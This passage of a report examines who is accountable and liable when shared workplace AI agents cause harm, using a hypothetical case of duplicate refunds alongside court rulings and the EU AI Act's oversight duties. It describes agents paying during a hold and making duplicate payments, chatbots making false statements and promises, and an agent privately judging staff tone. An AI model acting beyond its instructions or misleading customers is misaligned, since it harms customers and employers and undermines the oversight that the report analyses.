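| Supplier | It may have known how its agents handle timeouts. | Possibly, with safer retries as the default | It depends on what the company bought |

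Dev bears the most responsibility, especially for the duplicates. If his managers gave him two days to connect the agent and refused to pay for testing, they bear much of that responsibility instead. Ben and Chloe each bear a smaller share, limited to the payment during the hold. What the supplier owes the company is also a legal question.

The directors may find this untidy and decide that the head of support will be accountable for everything the agent does. Wiles gives similar advice: "Every agent is owned by a person", who is responsible if it does something wrong. Naming one person helps because customers and staff know whom to ask, and that person has a reason to prepare.

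But the head of support couldn't have prevented the duplicates that afternoon. Only two minutes passed between the timeout and the second batch, and she received no alert and wasn't in the channel. Even with the power to disable the channel agent, she might not have been able to disable the payment agent, which has its own account. If the directors change only her title, the same fault will cause the same loss, and they will have deliberately made her a moral crumple zone, the person chosen in advance to take the blame.

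Some people given the title of accountable person may not be able to demand the powers they need, which weakens the argument that the title can come first. A senior manager can sometimes demand them, but a junior developer who became a sponsor by default probably can't, and she may find out about her role only after something has gone wrong.

Before the head of support accepts, she should therefore have at least the power to pause both agents and to refuse a launch until the tests are finished, alerts about failures and unusual payments, and a budget for fixing faults. Her deputy needs the same. Two minutes would still be too short for her to stop the second batch by hand. But she could fairly answer for letting the agent run without software that rejected duplicates, because she had weeks to make that decision.

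She has little reason to use even these powers when the agent nearly always works. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. If the refunds agent fails once a year, a careful sponsor and a careless one will have the same results in most months. The company should judge her on what it can see before a failure, such as whether she has tested the pause control and whether the last timeout test produced any duplicate payments.

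## What the law requires and who is liable

The refunds company's directors can make the head of support accountable to them for the agent, but that decision doesn't bind a customer or a court. Anyone who sues needs a defendant who can appear in court and pay, and an agent can do neither. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit gives these reasons for expecting that courts won't treat agents as legal persons.

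Courts in two countries have refused to treat AI systems as legal persons. In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China held that an AI system has no civil status and can't make a binding declaration. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, wrote that an AI shopping agent "is a tool, not a person". Liability therefore falls on people and companies, but it is harder to decide which of them are liable.

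### Whose act it was

The American case, Amazon v. Perplexity, led to one of the first appeal rulings about an AI agent that takes actions. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an agent that can shop for the user. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

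Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the Amazon store. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and won a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court kept its decision in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

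The court said its narrow ruling decided only what "access" means in this statute, on these facts (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for compensation for a wrongful act). In comments below McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches law, says he thinks a supplier that does more to facilitate its users' activities could become the legally relevant actor.

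Comet's agent had one user and worked through her browser, whereas Claude Tag works for a whole channel, away from its users' machines and often through a service account. If such an agent entered a website against the site owner's wishes, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning wouldn't establish whether "the user" was Ben (who asked), Dev (who made the connection) or their employer.

### Five routes to a claim

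A claimant can usually try several routes at once. The details differ by country, but she broadly has to show the following:

| Route | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|
| The company's own negligence | The company owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, which caused her a kind of harm the law compensates |
| A statement or contract made through software | The statement or promise counts as the company's, and she reasonably relied on it or accepted it |
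| Employer liability | An employee committed a legal wrong while doing the job |
| Contract with the supplier | The supplier broke a term, this caused a loss, and no other term excludes the claim |
| Product liability | A product was defective and caused a kind of damage that the statute covers |

#### Statements and promises

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the web page it linked to ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

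Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading, that the airline made the statement negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

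*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision and doesn't settle the law, though people often cite it as if it did. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

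A German court has since reached a similar result with much fuller reasoning. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot had falsely told a visitor that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Nothing on the company's website made that claim. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell why it had given a particular answer.

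The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to the judgment published by the claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false claims with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which the court took as proof that the company had enough control all along. The company was also responsible for the IT contractor that built the chatbot. Because the case was about misleading advertising, the remedy was an order to stop and €260 in costs, not damages. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the decision in June as not final, with an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed.

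Later in May, a Munich court, LG München I (2026), held a search engine's operator directly liable for false claims about businesses in its AI-generated overviews. The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision similar to the Hamm and Air Canada cases as of June.

The Hangzhou court, by contrast, found the AI provider not liable. A man named Liang had asked a general-purpose AI app about a university, and its answer described a campus that didn't exist. The app then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that the promise didn't express the provider's will and that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on it. The provider had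 also displayed prominent warnings and used the industry's usual measures against errors.

The courts' views of reliance are hard to reconcile. The Hangzhou court thought users should know that generated text is uncertain, while the Hamm court thought many consumers trust a machine's answer more. But the facts also differed, because Air Canada and the German company put chatbots on their own websites to answer questions about their own business, whereas Liang's app answered questions about anything. An agent that tells a customer what her supplier will refund is much closer to the Air Canada and German chatbots.

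The law has long accepted that a company can bind itself to a contract through software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The statute doesn't settle whether the company authorised, or appeared to authorise, a particular promise.

A shared agent makes it harder to tell whose authority lies behind a promise. Suppose a channel included staff from a business customer, and the agent promised them a $5,000 credit after Ben suggested it. The customer would argue that the company had put the agent there to speak for it. The company would reply that everyone in the channel knew such credits needed Ana's approval. Because the agent posts under its own name, its message wouldn't show on whose authority it had made the promise.

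#### The company's own negligence

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises the state's general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. If a company's own arrangements were careless, a claimant doesn't have to identify the employee who made the mistake. The law treats the company as a single defendant, so the problem of many hands is less serious in court than it is in ethics.

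Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" (reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The rule covers the supplier, a firm that customised the agent, and the company that put it in a channel.

The statute removes one defence but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still present evidence that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) predicts that suppliers will argue that they took reasonable measures and that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

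As evidence of the risks accumulates, companies will probably find it harder to defend themselves by saying the harm was unforeseeable. A claimant could cite the known risks of retries and handoffs to argue that a careful company would have tested for them.

The claimant may find causation the hardest thing to prove. A setting, a model update, an instruction in the thread and a colleague's approval may have combined to harm her, and the company holds the records of all four. If those records are incomplete, she may not be able to show that better testing would have prevented the harm.

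#### Liability for an employee

In common-law countries, an employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Using an AI agent doesn't change this settled rule. If Ben carelessly pastes a customer's bank details into a public channel while instructing an agent, he and his employer may both be liable.

The rule fits less well when the agent made the error and no employee did anything wrong. The agent isn't an employee, so the employer can't be held liable for its error under this rule. The claimant would have to base the claim on the employer's own negligence.

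Some writers would close this gap by analogy with human agents. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since a company is already liable for a human writer's errors and for contracts that a human agent signs in its name. Frankfurt Kurnit similarly expects courts to ask whether the deployer authorised the agent's conduct, PYMNTS reports. A US court has also let discrimination claims proceed on an agency theory against Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, though that early ruling didn't decide whether the claims were true.

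In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, owes that person duties, and can be sued for exceeding her authority. None of this is true of an AI system, so the analogy between the two is imperfect. It also doesn't help when Ana and Ben, who both work for the deployer, authorise opposite things. The analogy is still attractive because a company shouldn't escape liability by replacing a clerk with software.

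#### The supplier's contract

*AI agent liability*, by the Australian firm Astris Law, warns that a supplier's terms usually shift the risk of an AI agent's outputs to the business using it. Those terms bind the supplier and the business, but not the business's customers or a regulator. The business can therefore owe a customer compensation that it can't recover from the supplier.

With a shared agent, the supplier can also point to the business's own choices, including the connections, the standing instructions and who could join the channel. When two suppliers' agents pass work to each other, each supplier can blame the other's agent. The business is in a better position if its contract sets a testable requirement, such as that a repeated order will never produce a second payment.

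#### Product liability

Product liability doesn't depend on anyone's carelessness. In the EU, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* expressly counts software as a product. It also allows a court to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

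The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the previous rules. Many summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give 9 December because the original text did, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the date by a day. EU member states have to write the rules into their own law.

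The Directive covers harm to natural persons, such as injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. If a defective agent deleted a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim against the agent's manufacturer. A company that lost $13,600 through duplicate refunds would have no claim under the Directive, because it isn't a natural person and purely financial loss isn't covered.

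It can also be hard to identify the defective product. The first agent, the payment agent and the payment system might each work as their makers described, yet together pay people twice. China's approach differs from the start, since the Hangzhou court classed generative AI as a service and required proof of fault.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anything goes wrong, and regulators enforce them with fines. It doesn't itself give an injured person a right to compensation, and the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025. A breach of the Act could still help a claimant argue that a company was careless.

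Its strictest duties for agents at work apply to "high-risk" systems:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. For office software, the Act doesn't list the fields, so a log could satisfy it without naming the requester or the approver.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard its output and stop it.
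- **Article 26** covers deployers, meaning the organisations that use the system. They must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

A sponsor who has a title but no power to intervene would not meet the requirement of authority and support. A setting that deletes an agent's transcripts after 30 days would conflict with the six-month minimum for keeping logs if the transcripts are the only logs.

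These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those for managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

#### When an office agent becomes high-risk

Most office agents, such as those that summarise threads, draft documents or issue refunds for billing faults, fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. But the high-risk list in Annex III includes systems intended to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

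A small change in an agent's job could put it on that list. If it gives each complaint to the next person on a rota, it probably stays off the list. If Dev tells it to send difficult complaints to whoever has replied most patiently over the past month, it allocates work based on individual behaviour. If it ranked staff each week by how quickly they close complaints, it would be evaluating their performance.

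The Google agent that privately commented on people's tone was near this line. Whether such a feature crosses the line depends on its intended purpose, which a supplier could describe as communication advice. The Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people. A company that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job can take on the heavier duties of a provider, the Act's term for a system's developer.

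In a shared channel, a system's purpose may change without anyone noticing. The supplier sold a general assistant, Dev connected it to the complaint system, and a team leader later asked it in a message who was slowest. One such question may not change the system's purpose, but a weekly report on who is slowest could.

#### Telling workers

Under Article 26, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. This duty will apply to systems for managing workers from December 2027.

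European data-protection law already requires employers to tell staff what personal data they collect and why, including messages in an AI agent's transcripts. This applies however the AI Act classifies the agent. Staff who know that an agent answers questions in a channel may not know that it also stores their conversations. Australia is adding rules too. Astris Law lists a New South Wales duty concerning digital work systems, as well as transparency rules for automated decisions that apply from December 2026.

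### Guidance from Britain and Singapore

In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's data-protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, said that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they deploy use personal information. It warned about purposes defined too broadly, agents that process more information than the task needs, and uncertainty over which company in a supply chain is responsible. The report is exploratory and creates no new duties, but the data-protection law behind it is binding.

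For the refunds channel, "refunding customers affected by a billing fault" is a specific enough purpose to show which payment records the agent needs, whereas "helping the support team" is so vague that it would be a poor reason to give the agent access to all of them.

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* the same month. It recommends limiting an agent's risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users to act responsibly. It also advises companies to decide which actions need a person's approval. Much of the framework overlaps with Articles 14 and 26, but it isn't limited to high-risk uses, so it fits an ordinary refunds agent better. It is voluntary, so ignoring it doesn't in itself break the law. A claimant might cite it as evidence of what a careful company would do, though a court could reject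 that argument.

### The refunds in law

**The customers** mostly gained from the mistake, so the first legal question is whether the company can get its money back. If the billing fault had overcharged them, the company owed them the first refund. Paying it early, against Ana's internal instruction to hold it, doesn't entitle the company to reclaim it.

The second refund was a mistaken payment, which the law in many countries allows the payer to recover. The agent's involvement probably makes little difference, since companies also recover payments that ordinary software sent by mistake. A customer may have a defence if she spent the money in good faith and it would be unfair to make her repay it. English courts call this defence change of position, and spending the money on groceries she would have bought anyway is usually not enough to establish it.

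Customers could have claims against the company if it handled the recovery badly. If the agent charged a customer's card without permission and her bank added a $35 overdraft fee, she could claim the fee from the company. In California, the company couldn't argue in its defense that the agent had acted alone. If the agent had instead told her in writing that the second $40 was compensation she could keep, she could cite Moffatt and the Hamm decision by analogy, though neither was about recovering a mistaken payment.

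**The employees** are unlikely to end up paying the loss. An employer's right to recover from a careless employee varies widely by jurisdiction. German labour courts, for example, generally excuse slight negligence and divide the loss between employer and employee when the negligence was more serious but not gross. Chloe would have a strong defence in any case, because the company gave her a summary that left out the hold.

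The company might still want to use the agent's transcripts to discipline someone. In Europe, it would need to have a lawful basis for this use and to have told staff about it. If the company then had the agent score every approver's performance from the same records, the refunds tool could become a high-risk system.

**The supplier** would be liable if it had promised that retries wouldn't create duplicate payments and they did. Without that promise, the company would find it hard to win, because Dev had connected a payment system without request numbers and the contract probably put the risk of the agent's actions on the company. Suing for negligence might not help, since courts in California and elsewhere often limit a business that has lost only money to claims under its contract. Even a successful claim might recover little if the contract capped damages at, say, three months' fees.
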